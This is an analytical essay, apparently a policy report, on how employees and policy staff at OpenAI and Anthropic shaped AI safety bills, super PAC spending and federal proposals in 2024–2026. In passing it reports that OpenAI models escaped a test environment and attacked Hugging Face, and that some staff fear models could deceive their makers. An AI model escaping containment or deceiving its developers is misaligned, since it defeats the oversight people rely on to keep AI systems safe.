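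The Assembly vote gives this account some support. Ghaffary (2024) reported a count of 41 to 9, the smallest possible majority in the 80-member Assembly, and ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* said the bill "squeaked by". Members can add their votes once the outcome is clear, which may explain why Wiener's office gave a count of 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. If even one of the first 41 members voted yes because of the amendments, the original bill might have failed. Before the vote, Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, thought some of the changes might help the bill pass.

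But the amendments won over few of the bill's declared opponents. OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce opposed the amended bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the legislature had added flexibility and clarity but still found substantial problems with the bill's underlying design. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI called the changes "more about optics than substance" and thought they appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" while doing little for universities and open-source developers.

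On the opposite reading, Anthropic used its reputation for caution to remove the part of the bill that would have had the most effect. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, noted that Anthropic's recommended changes loosened legal liability, though it thought the bill's framework was still intact. The theoretical case against Anthropic's approach is strong. Suppose a company worth $20 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $200 billion of damage, and a $500 million safeguard would remove the risk. The expected damage is $2 billion, so society should want the safeguard. But the company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so its expected loss from lawsuits is only $200 million, and it saves money by going without the safeguard. Lawsuits are therefore least effective at deterring the largest harms, which were the ones SB 1047 addressed.

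The final text let the attorney general ask a court to stop a dangerous release beforehand, and seek a fine where the threat was imminent. Some news reports understated this power, saying that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices until a catastrophe had happened. Amodei complained in August that injunctions still gave the state "broad authority to enforce the entire bill" before any harm. The state did lose the ability to fine a company for careless preparation that had not yet hurt or endangered anyone. That loss matters because a fine for a missing test is much easier to obtain than a court order halting a valuable product.

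It is harder to establish whether this was cover, meaning that the proposal received trust it did not deserve. Wiener turned down several of Anthropic's requests, including the one on whistleblowers, which a legislator would not do if he were deferring to a trusted adviser. He had also consulted safety groups, academics and start-ups, and dropping a new state agency saves money whoever proposes it. Anthropic had published its reasons, so opponents could attack them. Still, Anthropic was the first major developer to signal that it would work with Wiener on the bill, which gave its requests weight that the same requests would not have had from Meta, an opponent that offered no support in return.

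Newsom went on to veto even the softened bill, so a stronger one would hardly have become law.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September for reasons that had little to do with the clauses Anthropic had fought over. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models according to their cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might need to act alone if Congress did not act. That last point rejected OpenAI's main argument, although the veto was the result OpenAI wanted.

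Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised these criticisms while there was time to amend it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, criticized the idea of regulating uses instead of models, arguing that once a developer has built a dangerous system, the state cannot enforce limits on how people use it.

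Wiener also claimed that the debate had forced the major AI companies "to get specific" about the protections they could offer. This is truer of Anthropic than of OpenAI. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047.

### Two former employees answer OpenAI

Two days after Kwon's letter, William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of its policy staff, replied in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024). They told Newsom and the leaders of the legislature that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by the company's lobbying. Both had resigned after losing trust that OpenAI would develop its systems safely and honestly.

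They replied that the federal measures Kwon had cited neither protected whistleblowers nor stopped a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. If Congress did pass a law, it could override California's. They said SB 1047 would mostly require companies to do what OpenAI had already promised voluntarily, but would also make them show the public that they were doing it. Leaving the state would not exempt a company, they argued, because the bill applied to anyone doing business there. They added that OpenAI had also threatened to leave the EU over its AI Act and had not done so.

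They were also angry that Altman had called for regulation and now opposed it. This charge is weaker than their other points, because Altman had proposed a federal licensing regime to the Senate in 2023, and a company can consistently want federal rules and oppose state ones. An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position", Digital Trends reported.

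The pair treated Anthropic differently. They disagreed with some of its amendments but approved of how it had raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then assessed the result honestly. This is some evidence against the harsher reading of the amendments, since they would have had good reason to resent a company that gutted the bill. However, they belonged to the same circle of people worried about catastrophic risk as many of Anthropic's staff.

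Kokotajlo's public campaigning had already reached the legislature. In June he had joined more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google in asking for better protection for AI whistleblowers, according to The Markup (2024). A committee analysis for the California State Assembly quoted the opening of their open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", and explained that SB 1047 sought to strengthen companies' weak obligations to share what they know about AI's risks. The bill's whistleblower clauses survived Anthropic's request to narrow them, though the analysis does not establish that the letter was the reason.

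### The employees' letter and Kwon's note

In early September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a statement supporting it. ShiftDelete.Net's *Including OpenAI* reported that at least 37 of them worked for companies that opposed it (19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta). The signers expected the most powerful models to pose severe risks soon, and wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for them and adopt reasonable safeguards. The signers named in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* included Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner who had worked at Google; Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI smarter than humans; and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal.

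OpenAI did not try to stop its staff from signing. Kwon, whose name was on the company's letter of opposition, sent employees a note encouraging them to sign if they wanted to, Lapowsky reports. Four months earlier the company had been pressing departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, so this was a real change in how it treated public disagreement. But OpenAI gave up little by making it, because it had already lodged its opposition, and a company that lets its employees disagree looks more open than one that forbids it. The former employee who described these events to Lapowsky still asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation.

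The three companies did not change their positions. According to press reports that Lapowsky cites, OpenAI paused its plans for more office space in San Francisco while it pressed Newsom for a veto. The company would not comment. Some longtime employees were surprised that the company opposed a bill they considered fairly light.

This does not show that staff cannot influence their employers. The signers were addressing the governor, and by September the companies had already publicly committed to their positions. A private objection in the spring would have been a better test of staff influence, but there is no public record of one. OpenAI also had well over a thousand employees, so its executives could regard 15 signatures as a minority view, though many who agreed may have preferred not to sign.

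Anthropic's change of position is not clear evidence of staff influence either. The company changed its position after the bill changed, roughly as Dempsey had said it might. Neither of its letters shows whether anyone on the policy team had argued for supporting the original bill, or whether Amodei would have backed a stricter one. The letters do show that two companies with similar products and the same duties under the bill reached different conclusions about the same text. Commercial interest alone does not easily explain that, but a difference between their leaders could.

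A later statement drew far more signatures than the 2024 letter. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Executives could sign because the statement asked for a future capability and imposed no duties on their companies. The 2024 letter backed a specific bill that included fines, and its 37 signers knew that their employers wanted the bill to fail.

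None of the prominent signers Axios named in 2024 was a lobbyist. An OpenAI researcher could sign the letter without having to argue the opposite position at work, but a member of the government affairs team who signed would have had to keep asking Newsom's office for a veto or explain to Kwon why someone else should do it.

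## Staff pressure at OpenAI and the company's changes of position in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have protected AI developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. By September it was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules. Some of its employees complained to executives about the company's politics in the spring, while its positions were still changing. In contrast, the employees who backed SB 1047 in 2024 signed their letter only after their companies had committed to positions on the bill. OpenAI's changes in 2026 are therefore a better test of what staff pressure can do, if the complaints came before the changes and nothing else explains them better.

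### From a liability shield to mandatory audits

The Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes if they met transparency requirements that Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* describes as "very basic". OpenAI testified for the bill in April, while Anthropic opposed it. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that some OpenAI employees were also disappointed.

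In mid-May OpenAI reversed its position. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said the company had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbor for approval. Her explanation is hard to accept in full, since OpenAI had testified for the bill when it contained the safe harbor, and the sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI".

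OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a much stronger Illinois bill, SB 315. Like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, SB 315 makes the largest AI companies write a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It also requires outside auditors to check that they do. New York's legislators had dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act because the industry opposed it. Transformer believed that OpenAI had never endorsed third-party audits in a state bill until then. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had supported SB 315 from the start, thought its passage would be "a big advance for AI safety". The bill had been in the legislature since February under another number, so a stronger alternative was available when OpenAI testified for SB 3444.

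SB 315 passed. In August OpenAI went further and asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. SB 53 applies to AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. If unauthorised access to a model, or loss of control over it, causes injury or damage, they must normally report the incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. OpenAI wanted the law to make companies monitor models for break-ins and similar conduct during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It also asked for stronger security throughout development.

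In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, the company's policy chief, Lehane (2026), urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. He wanted governments to agree on when AI development "should slow or stop". He also endorsed four California bills on organisations that assess AI risks, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening by companies that make synthetic genes. The legislature had already passed all four, so OpenAI's support could affect only whether Governor Newsom signed them.

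The order of events matters for deciding what staff could have influenced:

| 2026 | What OpenAI or its president did | Known staff complaints beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | OpenAI disavowed the SB 3444 shield and backed SB 315 | Employees had expressed disappointment over SB 3444 |
| 1 June | OpenAI said no outside political group spoke for it | Employees had asked Lehane in May to clarify its ties to a super PAC |
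| 11 June | Greg Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the super PAC more | The May meeting and ten days of criticism on Slack |
| August | OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 | General concern about the company's politics, but no reported campaign on this law |
| September | OpenAI called for mandatory national rules | The same general concern, plus donations to a rival super PAC |

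Transformer does not give the exact date of the May meeting, so it could have taken place before or after Niedermeyer's testimony. The account of the meeting also comes from only one employee, who is unnamed. Employees had, however, made their disappointment over SB 3444 known before OpenAI dropped its support for the bill.

### Leading the Future and Brockman's pledge

Leading the Future, the super PAC at the centre of the staff complaints, began in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that its backers, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, were putting $100 million into supporting AI-friendly politicians in both parties. The group says it supports federal rules and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running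 for Congress.

The super PAC Leading the Future said that Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. Each of them gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to federal records cited by Gizmodo. They also gave $25 million between them to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. In February 2026, Leading the Future told the New York Times that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, but *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that it did not.

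The group's methods began to attract attention in April, when Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* described an AI-generated news site that attacked critics of the AI industry and had links to Targeted Victory, a firm central to Leading the Future's operation. One of the site's supposed reporters, apparently a bot, had asked Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, for an interview. Model Republic called the network "OpenAI's super PAC", which made Brockman's donations look like company policy.

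OpenAI's employees raised the matter with the global affairs team, and at a tense meeting in May they pressed Lehane to explain the company's relationship with the super PAC. By mid-May OpenAI had already begun to distance itself publicly from the group. Lehane told reporters that the company was not "so much into the tactics". On 1 June OpenAI published the statement on political advocacy in which it denied directing Leading the Future. It added that it had given nothing to any super PAC or candidate, and that groups campaigning on AI should not use astroturfing, meaning paid messages disguised as grassroots opinion. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of the statement beforehand.

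Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, was pleased that "we can now show congressional staff this blogpost". Some employees had already been defending the company. Obsolete reported that Roon, a popular pseudonymous employee, had written that it was a mistake to equate Leading the Future with OpenAI's global affairs team.

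However, the statement did not mention that Lehane had helped set up the group. He told WIRED that he had done so and had generally consulted with Brockman on political giving, but that he was not involved in the super PAC's daily work. Transformer found that people in AI policy circles also believed he had picked Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it.

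Nathan Leamer, who runs the super PAC's affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, gave a different account from OpenAI's. In May he told Transformer by text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffat, made every decision. OpenAI said that Lehane had been consulted only at the start. Leamer may have said "OpenAI" when he meant its president, Brockman, who funded Leading the Future, which in turn funded Build American AI. Even then, he would have seen little difference between Brockman's personal money and the company's.

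Jain's plan to use the statement in Congress shows how the same act can produce both influence and cover. Staff influenced the company by asking for a clarification and getting one. But an aide who read the resulting post would have learned only that no outside group spoke for OpenAI, not that the company's policy chief had advised on creating one. The employee handing it over could have believed every word. That omission was serious, but the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, went further than the evidence when it accused OpenAI of "outright lies", because the statement's denials could all be literally true.

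The argument inside the company continued after the statement. Within days, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor had run several anonymous X accounts that posed as independent users. Employees criticised the super PAC on the company's Slack for ten days, and their messages included a warning that researchers might leave for Anthropic.

On 11 June Brockman wrote to staff, "I feel terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company". He said it had become a distraction for people at OpenAI and that he had been thinking about how to "turn the ship". He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time", which did not rule out giving again. He did not announce the decision publicly, and it became widely known only when the New York Times reported it on 30 September.

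In July, seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC that favours tighter rules for frontier AI companies, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of it. He gave another $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores, and his known political donations came to at least $428,000. He told WIRED that he feared four years of research on AI's harms would "have gone to waste" unless it led to rules that held companies accountable. Wolfe gave $5,000, as did Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele, who also work on safety.

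OpenAI had explained Brockman's donation by saying that employees may give to political causes in a personal capacity, and the same principle protected these donors. But Brockman and his wife had given Leading the Future about 116 times as much as the seven employees gave its rival, Guardrails Alliance. By the end of June, Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000, a hundredth of what Leading the Future's main super PAC had taken in.

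### Other explanations

Staff pressure explains the June events best and the later calls for regulation least. Even in June, Brockman had his own reasons to stop funding the super PAC. His second payment was already late by the end of March, well before the meeting with Lehane, and in a May interview he said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. He may have been looking for a way out. But he didn't tell staff he would stop until they had criticised the super PAC for ten days, and the reasons he gave them were its effects on the company and its employees. It is reasonable to think the criticism led him to stop the payments rather than just delay them, or at least to disclose a decision he had already made. Guardrails Alliance, a rival campaign with an interest in saying so, credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI.

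Public opinion was turning against the industry at the same time. In the week of Niedermeyer's testimony, Transformer reported two polls that found overwhelming support for mandatory safety testing and a Gallup survey in which 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign by the organisers of a ChatGPT boycott, brought together more than 50 grassroots groups to ask politicians to refuse the super PAC's money. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that about a hundred Democratic campaign staffers made a similar appeal in an open letter in September. The letter came too late to affect Brockman's June message, but the general hostility began earlier and could have affected it.

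This explanation is hard to separate from staff pressure, because a scandal outside the company also gives employees more to complain about inside it. The super PAC's behaviour suggests that outside politics mattered a good deal. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after it had passed, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act despite having spent millions opposing its author. A year earlier, the two groups had run a $10 million campaign for Congress to override state AI laws. If OpenAI had no say over the groups, as it maintained, its employees' complaints are unlikely to have changed their position, and changing political conditions are a better explanation. If the groups were instead trying to please a donor, OpenAI had more influence over them than it admitted.

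Anthropic's opposition to the liability shield in SB 3444 and its support for SB 315 also made it harder for OpenAI to argue that a frontier company needed the first bill and could not accept the second. Lehane said that by September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on safety for several weeks.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The attack came too late to explain what happened in May or June, but it is by far the best explanation of the August proposal. OpenAI had discovered that a model could do serious damage before release, and it asked California to require closer monitoring and better security before release. In September, Lehane repeated a request that companies be required to notify any organisation whose protected systems their models had broken into, a situation that closely matches the Hugging Face attack.

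Lehane gave another reason for the September changes. He wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four California bills and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". He also cited an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which called for "extreme caution" as machine intelligence advances. If that essay helped change the company's position, technical staff did influence policy, but through a senior executive's argument rather than protest by lower-ranking employees.

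OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives 2027 as the target and describes Brockman as running the company day to day. Investors dislike political scandals, and supporting safety rules after the July attack could reassure them, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted. But investors would also have welcomed protection from lawsuits over catastrophes. The planned offering therefore explains why OpenAI distanced itself from Leading the Future better than it explains why the company gave up the liability shield.

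Commercial advantage explains OpenAI's August proposal better than it explains its other changes of position. In 2025 OpenAI opposed state rules by telling Newsom that large firms could absorb the costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". A year later that difference could help OpenAI by creating what Darren Kimura, the AI executive who warned about costs to start-ups, called a regulatory "moat". Yet SB 53's revenue threshold already excludes most start-ups, and Lehane wanted the federal rules to cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories. Such rules would burden OpenAI as much as its largest competitors.

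No single explanation for the SB 3444 reversal stands out. Transformer suggested that OpenAI might have come to better appreciate the stakes, or that Lehane might be "simply reading the room". The pressures on him included employees' disappointment, the polls, Anthropic's position and the ridicule the bill had attracted. A dated internal record showing that OpenAI had planned to keep supporting the shield and changed its mind when staff objected would settle the matter, but nobody has published one.

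### Why the researchers had leverage

The employees whom reporters named as critics or donors were researchers and research engineers. Their knowledge of how OpenAI builds and tests its models takes a long time to replace, and Anthropic, a direct competitor, would gain it if they moved there. OpenAI therefore had reason to take the warning about departures seriously, even though these employees had no formal role in policy.

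Policy staff have much less leverage than leading alignment researchers. OpenAI recruited experienced political operatives throughout 2026 and could probably replace a lobbyist sooner. A lobbyist who refused to testify for SB 3444 would have disrupted only one hearing. Policy staff can influence a position earlier, while colleagues are still drafting it, but they would have to rely on persuasion rather than the threat of leaving.

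The global affairs team also appears here mainly as the recipient of complaints from employees elsewhere in the company, who asked its chief to explain himself. Someone on his team may have agreed with them and used their anger to argue against the liability shield, since executives listen more closely to an objection when research staff share it. If so, the researchers' protest made a policy employee more effective, but the public could not see it. The known facts are equally consistent with the policy team resisting until executives decided that the dispute had become too damaging.

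Researchers' leverage also has limits. Around 1 October OpenAI fired three people from its safety team: Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, the outside group auditing the incident. He added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company had cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting and which she had asked it to remove.

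OpenAI said it fired the three researchers over a "breach of trust", while they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it has not published its detailed reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. In a joint letter, the three wrote that such abrupt firings were "chilling the open culture" of the company and that current employees were afraid to speak up.

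No one has shown that the dismissals were punishment for criticising the super PAC, but they show that OpenAI was willing to lose people with scarce technical knowledge when it judged that they had broken its rules. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that there had already been a spate of departures from the company's safety and alignment teams by August. Threatening to leave gives staff less influence at a company that has shown it can carry on after losing such people, although each departure also makes those who remain harder to spare.

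Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, took a more hopeful view in July. She told Fearn that the donations suggested OpenAI's employees felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders". Both observations can be right, because working with an outside auditor involves confidential information and donating to a rival super PAC does not.

### What the pressure did not undo

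Brockman's decision applied only to future gifts. Leading the Future kept the $25 million he and his wife had already paid, and it spent about $8.2 million opposing Bores, who narrowly lost his primary in June. Groups that favour AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him, so the super PAC's money was probably not the only reason for his defeat. But other legislators could see that the co-author of a state AI law had faced this spending and lost. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reported that Bores told The Intercept the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

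The group also remained well funded without the missing $25 million. It had taken $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), still had about $31 million available in July. By late October its network reported $34 million in cash, after spending $7.4 million on general election races. The Intercept found that the group had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog says breaks federal disclosure rules.

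Lehane kept his job and wrote the September call for mandatory regulation himself. OpenAI's politics changed less on data centres, an issue on which staff are not known to have objected. Yildirim cited a late-September Axios report that the company was one of the backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that plans to work with local politicians on standards for data centres and to prevent moratoriums on building them.

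## Anthropic: a company whose leaders and policy staff share the concern

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was developing AI recklessly, according to Mission Local. Many of the people they have hired since 2021 share their fear of the technology. This makes Anthropic a hard case for both sides. Supporters of safety-motivated policy staff can point to the several AI safety laws it has backed, but they have to explain what the staff added when the chief executive already agreed with them. Critics can reply that the founders would have taken the same positions with any competent lobbyists, but that doesn't explain why a company that only wanted to look responsible would suggest letting a government agency block its own products.

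### Anthropic's positions since SB 1047

In September 2025, a year after giving SB 1047 qualified approval, Anthropic endorsed the bill's successor, SB 53. Anthropic preferred SB 53 because it relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework (their own written rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks) and fines them for breaking it. Anthropic said that it and many other frontier companies already worked this way, but it wanted a law because companies might otherwise cut back their safety work to compete. It also asked that developers disclose more detail about their tests and that regulators have the power to update the rules.

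SB 53 was an easy bill for Anthropic to support. Legislators had already removed liability for catastrophes, and Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reported in early September that they had dropped third-party audits the week before. According to the California State Assembly analysis, other amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. Anthropic had asked for contractors to be left out of SB 1047, though there is no evidence that it repeated the request for SB 53. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue exceeded $47 billion, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, so the maximum fine equalled about eleven minutes of revenue.

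Anthropic's part in New York's RAISE Act is harder to establish. In July 2026 it wrote that it had supported newly passed transparency laws in several states, but it did not name them. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the loss of the RAISE Act's audit requirement to "heavy industry influence" but does not name the companies involved.

The record in Illinois is clearer. In April 2026 Anthropic opposed SB 3444, the liability shield that OpenAI was backing. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or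 severe emotional distress.

Anthropic also backed SB 315, the audit bill that became law in July, and says it was the first AI lab to do so, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Tech Jack Solutions' *Illinois Senate Passes SB 315* reports that legislators negotiated amendments directly with Anthropic and Senate Republicans, so the company helped shape the text. The law requires annual audits from 2028 and an anonymous channel for employees' complaints, with monthly updates to the complainant, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. But the auditors only check whether a company has followed its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough.

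Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it published the Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for federal law (Anthropic, 2026). It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. The evaluator could publicly disagree with a developer's conclusions.

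Anthropic suggests that a government agency could fine a company for releasing a dangerous model, forbid further releases, or in extreme cases restrict the use of a model already on the market. It presents these powers as options and says governments could start with something lighter. Under one optional safeguard, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. It could act only if the required reports or evaluations were missing or inadequate, or if the company or its evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. Even so, Anthropic asked for more than OpenAI had eight days earlier. OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

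Anthropic also set terms for federal preemption, in which Congress overrides state law. It would accept preemption only if the federal rules were at least as strong as its own proposal, and only for the specific subjects they covered. Complying with the rules would not give companies immunity from lawsuits under state law. However, Anthropic's proposal gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, the period it had requested for SB 1047, while Illinois's SB 315 gives them 72 hours. A federal law that met Anthropic's terms could therefore replace the Illinois deadline with one five times as long.

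| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Thought the benefits of the amended bill likely outweighed its costs | Opposed | Both opposed |
| SB 53 (California) | Endorsed before it passed | Lobbied against it, then asked in 2026 for a stronger version | Unclear |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Says it supported state transparency laws, without naming this one | Says it worked with legislators on it | Unclear |
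| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Opposed | Backed, then disowned the liability shield | Unclear |
| SB 3261 (Illinois) | Supported | Backed SB 3444 instead | Unclear |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Endorsed | Endorsed | No known endorsement |
| Federal preemption | Only in return for strict federal rules | Wants national rules and sees similar state laws as a route to them | Unclear |

Google and Meta left much less of a public record on these bills. Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress fought SB 315, but their opposition does not show what each member wanted.

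### Public First Action

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit advocacy group that Republican and Democratic strategists had founded to promote AI safeguards. The group's priorities closely match the company's and include transparency rules, limits on preemption, export controls on AI chips, and regulation of AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group said at the end of June it had raised more than $80 million. In July Anthropic (2026) gave the group another $20 million, arguing that transparency alone was no longer enough.

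Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reported that the group has ties to two super PACs, one Democratic and one Republican. A week after Anthropic announced its first gift, the Democratic one was spending $450,000 to help Alex Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Anthropic says both of its donations are for public education and policy work, and that the group cannot use them to influence elections. But if Anthropic's money pays for the group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

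Public First Action and its main opponent, Leading the Future, are closer on policy than their attacks on each other suggest. Both support some safeguards, and they differ most on preemption, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The article also says that Public First Action does not disclose its donors, although Anthropic disclosed its own gift.

### Why the comparison cannot isolate the policy staff

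Anthropic has backed stricter rules earlier and more consistently than OpenAI. Its policy staff may have contributed to that, but the founders chose both the staff and the positions, and would probably have approved strict positions whoever worked on policy. The company also selects applicants for their outlook. According to Transformer, they face at least six interview rounds, which include questions about their values and how they see the world.

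The companies' commercial interests also differ. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may pay extra for a supplier with a reputation for caution. Meta has released models that anyone can download, and no company can recall a model once thousands of people have copies. SB 3261's liability for harm to children would also have cost Anthropic relatively little, because Anthropic bars under-18s from its consumer chatbot, while OpenAI accepts teenagers.

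Comparing Anthropic with its own past avoids some of these problems, since Dario Amodei has run the company throughout. In July 2024, Anthropic asked California to give up most of its power to punish poor precautions before they caused harm. By June 2026, it was suggesting that an agency could ban releases before any harm occurred. Its federal proposal also extends whistleblower protections to contractors and to reports of any activity that seriously endangers the public. It had wanted SB 1047's whistleblower rules to leave out both.

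Anthropic says this shift happened because its models became more capable. In 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. That explanation is plausible, and a policy team could have used the same discovery to win an argument it had been losing. A change of chief executive did not cause the shift, but no public record shows who inside the company argued for the new position or whether anyone senior resisted it.

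By May 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed SB 315, an audit law, so a company evidently does not need Anthropic's founders or staff to support it. Anthropic's early support may still have pushed OpenAI towards endorsing it.

### What employees believe and what the company requests

The strongest criticism of Anthropic's policy work is that the company asks governments for much less than many of its employees think the danger requires. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, he called for a pause in development. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and reports that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their newest internal models can be released safely.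 Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

The penalties in Anthropic's federal proposal apply to models that a company has deployed or wants to deploy, so none of them would stop a company from training a model. The proposal offers testing, security rules and risk reports to an employee who fears that a model could deceive its makers before release, but it would not let the government block training, the stage that worries that employee most.

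Amodei does not dismiss these fears. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes his reply to Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and notes that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. Amodei had signed the July statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Anthropic has also committed to researching how to verify a slowdown and to discussing the subject with policymakers. The company's leaders therefore want governments to be able to slow development, but their detailed legislative proposal includes no way to do so.

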